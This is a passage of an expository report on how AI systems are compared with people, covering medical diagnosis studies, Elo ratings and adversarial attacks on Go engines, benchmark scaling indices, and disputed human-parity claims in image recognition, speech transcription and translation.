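Most of the accuracy comes from o3, and the panel mainly helps by reaching a similar score with far less testing. The physicians attempted only the 56 most recent cases, while the systems' scores cover all 304. This probably favours the physicians slightly, since the systems tended to do better on the recent cases.

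### The doctors without their books

The 21 physicians practised in the United States or Britain and had a median of 12 years' experience. Nori and colleagues told them not to use search engines, language models or any other outside source. This rule was much stricter than the one for MYCIN's rivals, who could use their textbooks. A doctor with a baffling case normally looks things up, asks a colleague or refers the patient to a specialist, so the physicians' score of 20 percent is weak evidence of how often such patients get a correct diagnosis.

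Nori and colleagues had two reasons for the rule. The journal's cases are online, so a physician could have found the answer by searching for the symptoms. Some search engines also show AI-generated summaries, and Microsoft wanted to measure the doctors' own ability without help from AI. Both are good reasons, but the rule changes what the comparison measures. A language model retains much of the medical literature from training, while the doctors could use only what they remembered. Offline textbooks would have reduced the doctors' disadvantage without revealing the answers.

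The choice of doctors matters too. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists, though many of these cases would normally go to specialists. The best of them diagnosed 41 percent of the cases correctly. They had no time limit, but Nori and colleagues asked them to complete as many cases as possible, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each, which is very little for a case that takes up several pages of a medical journal. Nori and colleagues call their physician figure a "first-order approximation" and ask whether a system with such broad knowledge should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital team.

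Microsoft measured part of the physicians' handicap in the version it published in *Science* in October 2026. Physicians with textbooks and online references diagnosed 36 percent of the journal cases correctly, compared with 22 percent without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, scored 83 percent. Access to references closed 14 points of the 61-point gap, or a little under a quarter. In 2025 Microsoft described its system as four times as accurate as physicians, while Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) called it more than twice as accurate. The system's score had barely changed, so most of the difference comes from letting the doctors look things up.

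The remaining 47-point gap is too large to be explained by a lack of access to books. Microsoft again tested only individual physicians, so it's still unclear how MAI-DxO would compare with specialists or with a team.

The *Science* paper also partly addresses the complaint that the journal's cases are unusual. On a second set of more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80 percent and physicians scored 47 percent. In a separate study of emergency diagnoses, an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67 percent of cases and physicians in 55 percent, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). The Public's Radio's *In real world test an AI model did better than ER doctors* adds that the researchers used text alone, whereas a doctor in an emergency room can also see and hear the patient. The two studies used different models and scoring rules, so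 their gaps aren't directly comparable.

The 304 journal cases also included no patients who were healthy or had a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure how often MAI-DxO diagnoses a disease the patient doesn't have. A system that always suspects something rare would do well on these cases but could do a lot of harm in a general practice, where most patients have something ordinary.

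### Trials that measure outcomes

Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO on real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. According to EconoTimes, researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. This will show how well the system works with patients who forget things or describe them badly. But doctors will still be the reference, so when a doctor and the system disagree, the comparison alone can't show which is right.

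A 2025 study at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, used both doctors' judgements and patients' reports. Penda and OpenAI had built an assistant called AI Consult, which checks a clinician's notes during the visit and warns of possible mistakes but leaves every decision to the clinician. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom and colleagues compared clinicians with and without the assistant across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the assistant made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors.

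The patients' own reports were less clear. In the group with AI Consult, 3.8 percent said at follow-up that they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The assistant may have helped patients a little, or it may mostly have prevented errors that patients recover from anyway. The study was too small to distinguish these possibilities reliably. An 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of half a percentage point, at the usual 5 percent significance level, would require follow-up answers from about 24,000 patients in each group, which is more people in total than the number of visits Korom and colleagues compared.

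Breast cancer screening is one of the few areas where researchers have run a trial large enough to judge AI by patient outcomes. The Swedish MASAI trial, which published its main results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, randomly assigned more than 105,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to screening with an AI program. The program estimated each scan's risk, sent most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas for them. The researchers then counted interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due.

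The AI group had 82 interval cancers, 12 percent fewer than the 93 in the standard group. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more, which stays below the 20 percent increase the researchers had decided in advance to tolerate. The trial therefore shows that AI-supported screening is not much worse than standard screening, but not that it prevents interval cancers.

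This count avoids the problem that limited MYCIN's score. An answer key from radiologists would have left out any tumour they all missed. In the trial, a tumour that grows after a clear result counts against the method that missed it, whatever any expert thought of the scan. A machine can therefore prove better than every available specialist, provided its advice improves patients' outcomes.

Measuring outcomes also changes what researchers are testing. Both groups had radiologists in the Swedish trial and clinicians in Nairobi, so researchers were comparing care with and without the machine. An accurate system can fail such a trial if doctors ignore its warnings or the disease it finds has no treatment, and a mediocre one can succeed if it catches the mistakes that tired people make.

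Someone still has to choose which outcome to count, and that choice can hide harm. A patient with a cold who receives an unnecessary antibiotic will probably report feeling better a week later, so a follow-up call would not reveal the mistake. The doctors who graded MYCIN's prescriptions could object to a drug that a patient didn't need.

Outcome trials are also slow. The Swedish researchers enrolled women in 2021 and 2022, then waited two years for interval cancers to appear. Image-reading programs change slowly enough for the result to remain useful, but a language model from 2022 was obsolete long before 2026. Hospitals that want outcome evidence for a chatbot will therefore usually have to rely on a trial of an older version.

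## Chess and Go: ratings after machines pass the best players

The rules of chess and Go determine who has won, so a match between a person and a program needs neither a judge nor an answer key. A match can show in days that a program is better than every human player, whereas a screening trial takes years. Measuring how much better the program is is harder, because even the best human opponent soon loses almost every game.

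### How Elo ratings work

Chess federations measure strength with a system that Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physicist and chess master, devised for the United States Chess Federation. It adopted his system in 1960, and the international federation, FIDE, followed in 1970. The difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of a game between them:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_opponent − R_player)/400))

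E is the player's expected score, counting a win as one point and a draw as half a point. Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A player rated 200 points higher than the opponent has an expected score of 0.76, and one rated 400 points higher has an expected score ten times the opponent's.

Federations update the ratings by comparing actual scores with expected ones. A player expected to score 2.88 points in five games who scores 2.5 falls short by 0.38. With a multiplier of 32, the player loses about 12 rating points.

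The rating formula predicts results using only the difference between players' ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would leave every prediction the same. A rating of 2,450 therefore has meaning only within the pool of people who earned their ratings against one another. Chess players find it informative because they know what others with that rating can do. Most players rated 2,450 hold the title of International Master or International Grandmaster.

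### Why people can't rank strong engines

A person rated 400 points below an engine (a chess or Go program) has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10), or about 0.09 points a game. At 800 points below, the expected score is 1/(1 + 100), or about 0.01, so the person needs about 100 games to score one point.

Suppose a grandmaster plays 100 games against an engine rated 800 points above him and 100 against one rated 1,000 points above him. He can expect about one point against the weaker engine and a third of a point against the stronger one, and he could easily score nothing against either. He would have to play each engine about 2,200 times to have an 80 percent chance of showing which is stronger at the usual 5 percent significance level. Fewer than thirty games between the two engines could settle the question.

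The estimated rating gap becomes very unstable when one side wins almost every game. If a grandmaster scores one point in 100 games against an engine, the Elo formula puts the engine 798 points ahead. If he gets one draw and loses the rest, the estimate rises to 920, and if he scores two points, it falls to 676. If he scores nothing, the formula gives no finite answer, and FIDE's conversion table assigns 800 points to a perfect score. The formula is also least reliable for mismatches like these, since statistical tests have found that weaker chess players do better than Elo's model predicts.

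### From Deep Blue to engine-only ratings

Human opponents were still a useful test of chess computers in May 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5. That score corresponds to a lead of only 58 rating points. If Kasparov had drawn the last game, the match would have been tied.

Machines passed the best Go players almost two decades after they passed the best chess players. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, by four games to one, which corresponds to a lead of 241 Elo points. The next year it beat China's Ke Jie 3–0. DeepMind then tested a new version, AlphaGo Zero, against the one that had beaten Lee. AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games, an improvement that games against humans could not have shown.

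Facebook's program ELF OpenGo also moved from human opponents to machine ones. According to Facebook AI (2019), a prototype won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. A 20–0 record is statistically compatible with any rating lead above roughly 317 points, so it sets a minimum for the prototype's lead but no maximum. The next version beat the prototype in 60 percent of their games, a gain of about 70 points. Agreement with human experts had also stopped being a useful measure of progress, because the new version's ability to predict professionals' moves levelled off within the first tenth of its training while its play kept improving.

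KataGo, a free program that is now the usual reference in Go research, later beat ELF OpenGo. Part of the evidence that KataGo is superhuman is therefore indirect, since it beat a program that had beaten the professionals. A chain of such results can show that each new engine is stronger than the last, but it is much less reliable for measuring the total difference in strength. If each of nine links has a standard error of 20 rating points, the standard error over the whole chain is 60. More games would reduce that error, but they wouldn't help if an engine wins by exploiting habits peculiar to its predecessor. Its rating would then overstate its improvement against anyone else, including people.

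An engine's rating can be compared with a person's only if enough recent games between engines and people link the two rating lists. If the lists are linked this way and the best engine is rated 3,600, it is 718 points above Magnus Carlsen's record FIDE rating of 2,882. That gap predicts that Carlsen at his peak would score about one point in 63 games against the engine.

Researchers can still place an engine on a human rating scale if it plays at about human strength. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the website of a project on weaknesses in Go programs, describes an engine whose human-scale rating the project's researchers estimated from games against KataGo. The estimate was 3,877, comparable to the strongest professionals. The researchers checked it by letting the engine play the public on a Go server and by paying professionals to play it. An engine 1,000 points stronger would have won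 nearly all of those games, so the results would have been of very little use for checking its rating.

### A match with two stones' handicap

Go players get around this problem by giving the weaker side extra stones at the start. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap. Yangcheng Evening News's *South Korean Go Player Shin Jin-seo Beats the AI KataGo* (2026) equates the handicap to a lead of about 17 points of territory. Shin had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. He lost the first game badly, then won the second by 4.5 points after simplifying the position early to protect his lead. He won the deciding game by 11.5 points, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *Go World No. 1 Comes from Behind to Beat AI KataGo* (2026).

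A close match like this one measures the players' relative strength more precisely than a one-sided match of the same length. If draws are impossible, a game between equals provides about 25 times as much information as a game between players 800 rating points apart. The result suggests that KataGo's advantage over the best human was around two stones under these time limits, though luck could have had a large effect over only three games.

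Handicap stones don't convert neatly into rating points, because a head start is worth more to a player who can keep it. Shin Jin-seo began the last game with an estimated 99 percent chance of winning, but he had lost the first game from the same kind of start. The estimate applies to a player who would play the rest of the game as well as an engine.

PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* wrongly repeated a report that the grandmaster was the first human to defeat KataGo. A much weaker player had beaten it repeatedly three years earlier, with no handicap.

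### Weak programs that beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs called adversaries solely to beat KataGo. Go engines normally learn by playing themselves, but the adversaries played a frozen copy of KataGo. They learned only from their own moves and could use KataGo's network to predict its replies. Training them took less than 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo.

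The most successful adversary uses a "cyclic attack", in which it leads KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group and then surrounds the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. The adversary won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and still won 72 percent when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move.

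The same adversary loses to amateurs. A 97 percent score against KataGo would put it about 600 points above KataGo, but KataGo is stronger than the professionals, the professionals are stronger than the amateurs, and the amateurs beat the adversary. No set of Elo ratings can fit all four results, because Elo gives each player a single number and so cannot represent a cycle in which each player is stronger than the next.

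People can learn the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who co-wrote the paper, used it in 2023 to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program without a computer's help during play. The online post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* (2023) concluded from such wins that the engines shouldn't be called superhuman. That is fair if "superhuman" means that no person can beat them. But a rating measures average results against the opponents a player meets, and before 2022 none of KataGo's usual opponents, human or machine, had looked for this weakness, so KataGo could be rated hundreds of points above any professional and still lose to someone who knew the attack.

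Defences have helped only partly. KataGo's developer began adding examples of the attack to its training in December 2022, and later versions defended well against the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new adversaries against these versions in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One of them won 56 percent of its games against KataGo's May 2024 network, even when KataGo used a very large amount of search.

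The researchers also tried two defences. In one, an attacker and a defender trained against each other for nine rounds. The last attacker still won 42 percent of games against the final defender at the same high level of search. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the defender's computing, won 81 percent at a lower but still superhuman level of search. The other defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, which cyclic attacks also beat. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that blocking any single known attack was quick and easy, but the engines failed against new variations, which human players find no harder to handle than the original attack.

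### Human players after AlphaGo

Linking human and machine ratings also assumes that human skill stays constant. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They compared each move with the one KataGo would have chosen. A move that matched KataGo's choice scored 100, and any other move lost one point for each percentage point by which it lowered the player's chance of winning relative to that choice.

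The scores for professional Go players' moves hardly changed for 66 years, then rose clearly after AlphaGo's victory and the public release of strong engines. They rose by an average of about 0.6 points for familiar moves and 1.1 for novel ones. A novel move is the first in a game to produce a sequence that nobody in the records had played before. Players also began to depart from known sequences earlier.

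Shin and colleagues argue that memorising the engines' openings can't fully explain why professionals' scores rose. Scores also rose for moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and for moves made just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's choices. They also rose between moves 21 and 50, although 99 percent of games had reached an unrecorded sequence by move 21.

A competitive Go player disputes this in the blog post *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*. The critic argues that Go players memorise patterns for one corner or side rather than whole boards, and that these patterns hardly affect one another early in the game. In one of the critic's games, the overall position was new by move 7, but both players were still following memorised local patterns at move 36. Early positions also offer many moves that are almost equally good, so a player can differ from KataGo's first choice and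 still be playing from memory.

The critic also objects that the study covers only the first 60 moves of games that typically last about 240. Shin and colleagues chose that limit because people's learning from AI seemed to be concentrated in those moves. An earlier study by a related group had found no improvement after move 60, but the critic thinks players make most of the important decisions after that point. The scoring rule may also exaggerate early mistakes. On an empty board, changing White's compensation for moving second by one point moved an engine's estimate of White's chances from 60 to 44 percent, while a one-point mistake late in a lopsided game would barely change the estimate.

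The critic seems right that the novelty tests don't rule out memorisation. The data show that professionals now open more like KataGo, but they don't show that professionals have become better at Go. KataGo also did the grading, so a player who copied its openings without understanding them would still have scored higher.

Elo ratings can't show whether professionals as a group have improved, because they would stay the same if every professional improved by the same amount. The same rating could therefore stand for different levels of play in 2016 and 2026. An engine rated on the human scale in 2016 would seem to have kept its lead even if players had partly caught up.

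### Rating models against questions

The same mathematics works when the opponent is a question instead of a player. Item response theory, which test designers developed for human exams, estimates the ability of the people taking a test and the difficulty of its questions together. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability and β is the question's difficulty. A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. This is Elo's formula in other units, with one unit of ability equal to about 174 Elo points. *Messier* (2026), a collection of AI agents' attempts at tasks from many benchmarks, uses this version to rank models.

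Other versions allow for differences between questions. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) adds a number for how sharply each question separates strong models from weak ones, and a minimum chance of a correct answer to account for guessing. On a question with four options, that minimum is 25 percent, so a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 62.5 percent chance of being right.

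This solves a problem with plain averages, which depend on how many easy questions a test contains. It can also put models that have taken different tests on the same scale, provided enough other models have taken both. But a question that every strong model gets right does little to separate them, just as a human chess player rated 800 points lower does little to separate strong engines. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* removes any question that the three strongest models all answer correctly and measures ability on the rest. Model results, rather than expert judgment, therefore determine when a question is no longer useful. A question with a wrong answer key could survive this filter indefinitely, because models that answer it correctly are marked wrong.

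### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI uses item response theory to combine many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Frontier Lag* (2026), which uses the index to measure how outdated the models in academic studies are, describes the method. Epoch takes scores from benchmarks of coding, mathematics, general knowledge, writing and agentic tasks, and rescales them so that random guessing scores zero. If a model has several scores on one benchmark, for instance because it ran with different amounts of reasoning, Epoch keeps the best. It then estimates the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together, and fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

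On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140, where scores follow the logistic curve with a slope of 0.1 per index point, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would score 27 percent and GPT-5 would score 73 percent. A model at 170 on the index would score 95 percent and one at 190 would score 99 percent, so the benchmark would barely distinguish them. Epoch can keep extending the scale by adding harder benchmarks, much as Go programmers kept finding stronger engines to play against.

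Epoch's choice of 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is arbitrary. Epoch could have set the two models at 0 and 1 without changing any prediction. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) builds a similar scale on which the May 2024 version of GPT-4o is zero. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) uses another to track the price of AI services and states that the scale's origin and unit are arbitrary. Only the order of the models can be safely compared across such scales, and *Messier* uses that order for its comparison with Epoch's index, which covers 74 models.

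Epoch's index is therefore good for ranking models and tracking their progress, but a score of 150 doesn't show whether a model is better than a doctor or a software engineer. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes this as the tradeoff for combining so many benchmarks. It contrasts the index, which has no link to a quantity that people can interpret, with time horizons, which use the same kind of statistics but tie ability to hours of human work.

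Epoch could add people to the index by having them take the same benchmarks, though a fair comparison would have to allow for the models' scores being the best of several. Even then, a single score might describe people poorly, because people and models find different things hard, so a chemist and a model could both score 150 but fail quite different questions.

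## Claims of human parity in vision, speech and translation

Between 2015 and 2021, researchers announced that machines had matched or beaten people at naming objects in photographs, transcribing telephone calls, translating news and answering questions about short texts. A claim of human parity means that a machine scored the same as people on the same test. Unlike chess, these tests need an answer key or a judge, and someone has to choose and instruct the people who take them.

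The early claims failed for different reasons. The image claim relied on one person's score. In speech, the human error rate depended on how carefully the transcribers worked. In translation, the judges weren't professional translators and saw one sentence at a time. The answer keys for images and speech also contained many errors, and the errors in the speech keys made the machines look worse than they were.

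### One annotator's 5.1 percent

In the ImageNet challenge, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, including cowboy boots and more than a hundred breeds of dog. A program could make five guesses per photograph and was right if one matched the label. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) measured human error on the same terms in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. They found the task extremely hard for untrained people, who often didn't know that the right category existed, so the researchers relied on two annotators who practised first.

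The first annotator practised on 500 images, then got 5.1 percent of 1,500 test images wrong. GoogLeNet, the winning program of 2014, got 6.8 percent wrong on the same test images. The second annotator practised on only 100 images and got 12.0 percent of 258 test images wrong, about twice GoogLeNet's 5.8 percent on the same images. People went on to quote the first annotator's 5.1 percent as human performance, but GoogLeNet would already have counted as superhuman if the second annotator had been the baseline. It would have been far behind a baseline that combined the two, since both annotators were wrong on only 2.4 percent of the 204 images they both labelled, while GoogLeNet got 4.9 percent wrong.

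In early 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers: Surpassing Human-Level Performance on ImageNet Classification*, a paper from Microsoft, reported an error of 4.94 percent, 0.16 points below the human annotator's 5.1 percent. The annotator's score was based on 1,500 images, which gives a 95 percent interval of about 4.0 to 6.2 percent. The difference could therefore easily have been due to chance, even if one annotator could represent people in general.

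About 37 percent of the first annotator's mistakes came from confusing similar animals, and another 24 percent from not realising that a category was on the list. An expert who knew the animals and the list better would have avoided many of these mistakes.

### Five labellers and a dog judge

*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) repeated the comparison with more people and a better answer key. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, but a picture labelled "desk" may also show a laptop, a keyboard and a mouse. Allowing five guesses makes up for this but makes other images too easy. For example, ImageNet has labels for five kinds of turtle, so a program that recognises a turtle can guess all five.

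Three of the researchers therefore reviewed every label that 72 models had proposed for 40,683 images, and accepted all the correct ones. Five of the researchers then trained for the test. They wrote a labelling guide, had 100 example images for each category, and got help with difficult dog breeds from a competition judge with 20 years' experience. Each labelled 2,000 images, half from ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a newer set that four of the same researchers had collected in almost the same way. The table gives the percentage each got right with a single guess.

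| Participant | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet, objects only | ImageNetV2, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| Labeller A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Labeller B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Labeller C | 96.2 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| Labeller D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| Labeller E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 |

By this measure, the models of early 2015 were 3 to 9 points worse than the five labellers, so the first claims of superhuman performance were wrong. By 2020 the best model roughly matched people on ImageNet's own photographs. Labeller E beat it by 1.8 points, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

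The model lost its parity with the human labellers on the new photographs. Its score fell by 5.9 points, while no labeller's fell by more than one. Models train on images that closely resemble ImageNet's test images, which seems to have given them an advantage that didn't carry over even to a near copy of the test.

The average also combines two opposite gaps between people and the model. All five labellers beat the model on objects. Of the ten images that all five got wrong, nine showed dogs and one showed a monkey. People would have been clearly ahead on a test with fewer dogs.

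Three of the five labellers had helped write the answer key, though they then stayed away from the images for six months. The other two, D and E, had never seen the images, and both still scored above the best model. All five were machine learning researchers with a reason to persevere through a task that took a median of 36 hours, so their scores are better evidence of what people can do with training than of how people usually perform.

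### How many ImageNet labels are wrong?

Russakovsky and colleagues estimated that 0.3 percent of the labels were wrong, based on 5 errors in their 1,500 images. They found these errors while inspecting the mistakes of GoogLeNet and the first annotator, so they would have missed any wrong label that both had included in their five guesses.

Later estimates of label errors in ImageNet's validation images, which researchers use for most published scores, are far higher. Expert reviewers in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) put the share of wrong labels closer to 20 percent. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 images and found about 12 percent of the labels wrong. A third of the images had more than one valid label, and 3.8 percent showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. Earlier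 relabelling projects had found more than one valid label on only 11 to 22 percent of images. Volkov and colleagues attribute the difference to their initial instructions to annotators to label every object they could find.

The wrong labels affect some models more than others. With the new labels, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from 72.5 to 77.6 percent, while that of EVA-02, a model trained on ImageNet, stayed close to 91.3 percent. On images that had one valid label and were originally mislabeled, GPT-5.4 was right 46 percent of the time and EVA-02 36 percent. EVA-02 is still much better overall, but it has probably learned some of the mistakes in the old labels, which would give it an advantage on them that a person who knows the right answer doesn't have.

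The new key also combines human and model judgments. In an earlier trial on difficult images, when the trained annotators disagreed with the older model GPT-4o, they accepted its answer about half the time. Volkov and colleagues now show annotators several models' suggestions. They conclude that people and models together label better than either alone, and that a model alone labels better than crowd workers. Comparing a model with unaided people on this key would be awkward, since models helped to write it.

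### Microsoft and IBM measure human transcribers

Speech researchers score a transcript by its word error rate, which is the number of words it gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words in a reference transcript. For years they quoted 4 percent as the human rate on telephone conversations, but the only source for that figure was a "personal communication".

*Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) measured the human error rate directly. Microsoft already sent recordings to a commercial transcription company every week, and one week the researchers added a standard test set from 2000 without telling the transcribers that it was special. One person transcribed each short segment and another corrected it. Microsoft's system made slightly fewer errors than the transcribers on both parts of the test, Switchboard, in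 which strangers discuss a set topic, and CallHome, in which friends and relatives talk freely.

IBM doubted the human figures and commissioned its own. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), Saon, Kurata and colleagues used three transcribers whom the supplier had selected for their past work and trained in the conventions of the reference transcripts. Each spent 12 to 14 hours on each hour of speech, and a fourth, senior transcriber then checked the result.

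| Transcriber | Switchboard error (percent) | CallHome error (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's routine service | 5.9 | 11.3 |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8 | 11.0 |
| IBM's three transcribers, before checking | 5.3 to 6.1 | 6.9 to 8.7 |
| IBM's three transcribers, after checking | 5.1 to 5.6 | 6.8 to 7.8 |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5 | 10.3 |

Saon and colleagues used their best transcriber as the human reference, with word error rates of 5.1 percent on Switchboard and 6.8 percent on CallHome, and concluded that machines had not reached parity. On Switchboard, that conclusion depends on which transcriber is the reference, because IBM's system beat one of the three checked transcripts and lost to the other two. Microsoft's lead on Switchboard was only 0.1 points, or about 21 of the test set's roughly 21,400 words.

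On CallHome, IBM's system made more errors than each of the company's three transcribers, even before their transcripts were checked. Stolcke and Droppo, who had worked on Microsoft's claim, suggest in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017) that IBM's transcribers did much better than Microsoft's because they could hear the whole conversation. Microsoft's transcribers heard only isolated segments. This gave people and the system the same input but took away the context people use to work out an unfamiliar name. Microsoft's transcribers also left out many more short words. On CallHome, they omitted "I" 73 times, compared with 20 times for IBM's best transcriber.

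IBM also pointed out that 36 of the 40 Switchboard speakers appeared in the systems' training data. This overlap seems to have helped the systems less than one might expect. Microsoft's system had a higher error rate on the four new speakers, at 7.5 percent against 5.9, but so did the human transcribers, who had not trained on any of the speakers, at 7.7 percent against 6.0.

Stolcke and Droppo note that using more transcribers, or letting them confer, would lower the human error rate further, and ask how much human effort a baseline should allow. That depends on what the comparison is for. A company that wants to replace its routine transcription service should use Microsoft's figure, but anyone claiming that machines transcribe speech as well as people can should use a baseline at least as strict as IBM's.

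### A corrected key for Switchboard

The reference transcripts also contained errors. Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, paid a linguist to correct them. Most of the corrections restored contractions that a script had expanded, such as "I'm", which it had changed to "I am". The team also stopped penalising systems over hesitations and sounds such as "uh-huh". The measured error of a newer IBM system fell from 4.63 to 2.30 percent, so the old transcripts and scoring rules had accounted for about half of it.

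Under the new rules, the two best commercial human transcription services scored 4.33 and 4.84 percent. The linguist could consult the human services' transcripts but not the machines', so any bias in the corrections should have favoured the human services. IBM's system had the advantage of receiving recordings already cut into utterances. Microsoft's commercial service worked from whole recordings, as the human services did, and scored 4.50 percent, between the two. Machines had therefore reached parity with good commercial human transcription by 2022.

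Results since then depend on the recording and the listener. *Too Good to Be True* (de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026) tested 20 people and several speech models on short recordings. In background noise, the people got 85.6 percent of words right and the best model got 95.0 percent. The larger models also scored higher than the people in every other condition. But the listeners were not professional transcribers, and one family of models sometimes got stuck repeating itself so badly that the researchers had to count those scores as zero to avoid distorting the averages.

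Careful human transcribers may still be more accurate than machines on ordinary recordings. In *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026), the machine's transcripts differed from the human reference in 5.14 percent of words, twice the 2.57 percent by which two human transcribers differed from each other. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) reports that the leading systems still make more errors on spontaneous speech, with 5 to 12 percent of words wrong, compared with about 2 percent when people read aloud.

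### Translation parity and its judges

In 2018 Microsoft claimed parity in translation as well. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) reported that the system's translations matched those of professionals on a standard set of news stories and were significantly better than crowd-sourced translations by non-professionals. Translation has no single right answer, so people had to judge the quality.

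The claim defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the quality scores of machine and human translations. Like Feigenbaum's pass rule, this definition favours the machine when the study is small.

The judges were bilingual crowd workers who rated sentences one at a time. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked professional translators to compare the same machine output with a human translation. The professionals had no significant preference on accuracy of meaning when they saw single sentences, but they preferred the human translation when they saw whole documents. A system that translates each sentence separately may give the same company two different names, and a judge who reads only one of the sentences can't notice the inconsistency.

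*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral et al., 2018) found a problem with the test. Part of the Chinese text had been translated from English, so the machine was translating it back. Translated text tends to be simpler than text written by a Chinese journalist. On text originally written in Chinese, the human translations were better. Professional translators also agreed with one another more than non-experts did, and were better at telling the human and machine translations apart.

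*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), written by several of these critics, found significantly fewer errors in the professional translations than in Microsoft's. It recommended that evaluations use professional translators as judges, whole documents, and texts originally written in the source language.

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag et al., 2021) compared judges on a larger scale. Professional translators marked every error, with its type and severity, in the output of leading systems from WMT, a yearly conference that runs the field's main competition. They ranked the systems very differently from WMT's crowd workers and put the human translations clearly first, whereas the crowd workers had put some machine translations level with or above the human ones. Crowd workers can tell whether a sentence reads smoothly, but by 2020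 this no longer helped much in ranking translations, because nearly all the systems' sentences did.

These results come from systems that are now obsolete, so they don't show that professionals would still prefer the human version today. WMT's organisers were cautious after large language models entered the competition. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) subtitled their report "The LLM Era is Here but MT is Not Solved Yet", and in the next year's report Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) called for an end to easy test sets.

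Human reference translations then largely disappeared. For the 2026 competition, WMT (2026) announced that any reference translations would be machine output that people had edited or software had selected and reviewed. WMT also planned to have human evaluators compare the systems' translations with one another. This is a sensible way to rank strong systems, but it can't show how any of them compares with a good translator working alone.

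### SuperGLUE's human score

Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues released SuperGLUE in 2019. It combines eight tests of language understanding, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They took the human scores for four tests from earlier papers and hired crowd workers to answer a sample of the questions from the other four. The human average was 89.8, and in January 2021 Microsoft announced that its model DeBERTa had surpassed it with 90.3.

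People still scored higher on five of the eight tests. DeBERTa's lead came mainly from MultiRC, where the reader judges several possible answers to each question about a paragraph. DeBERTa scored 76.0 on it and people scored 66.9. Without MultiRC, people would have had the higher average, 93.1 to 92.3. The human score on MultiRC is low partly because half of that score counts a question only if the reader judges every answer correctly, which people did on 52 percent of questions. Careless readers, ambiguous questions or a faulty answer key could each produce such a figure.

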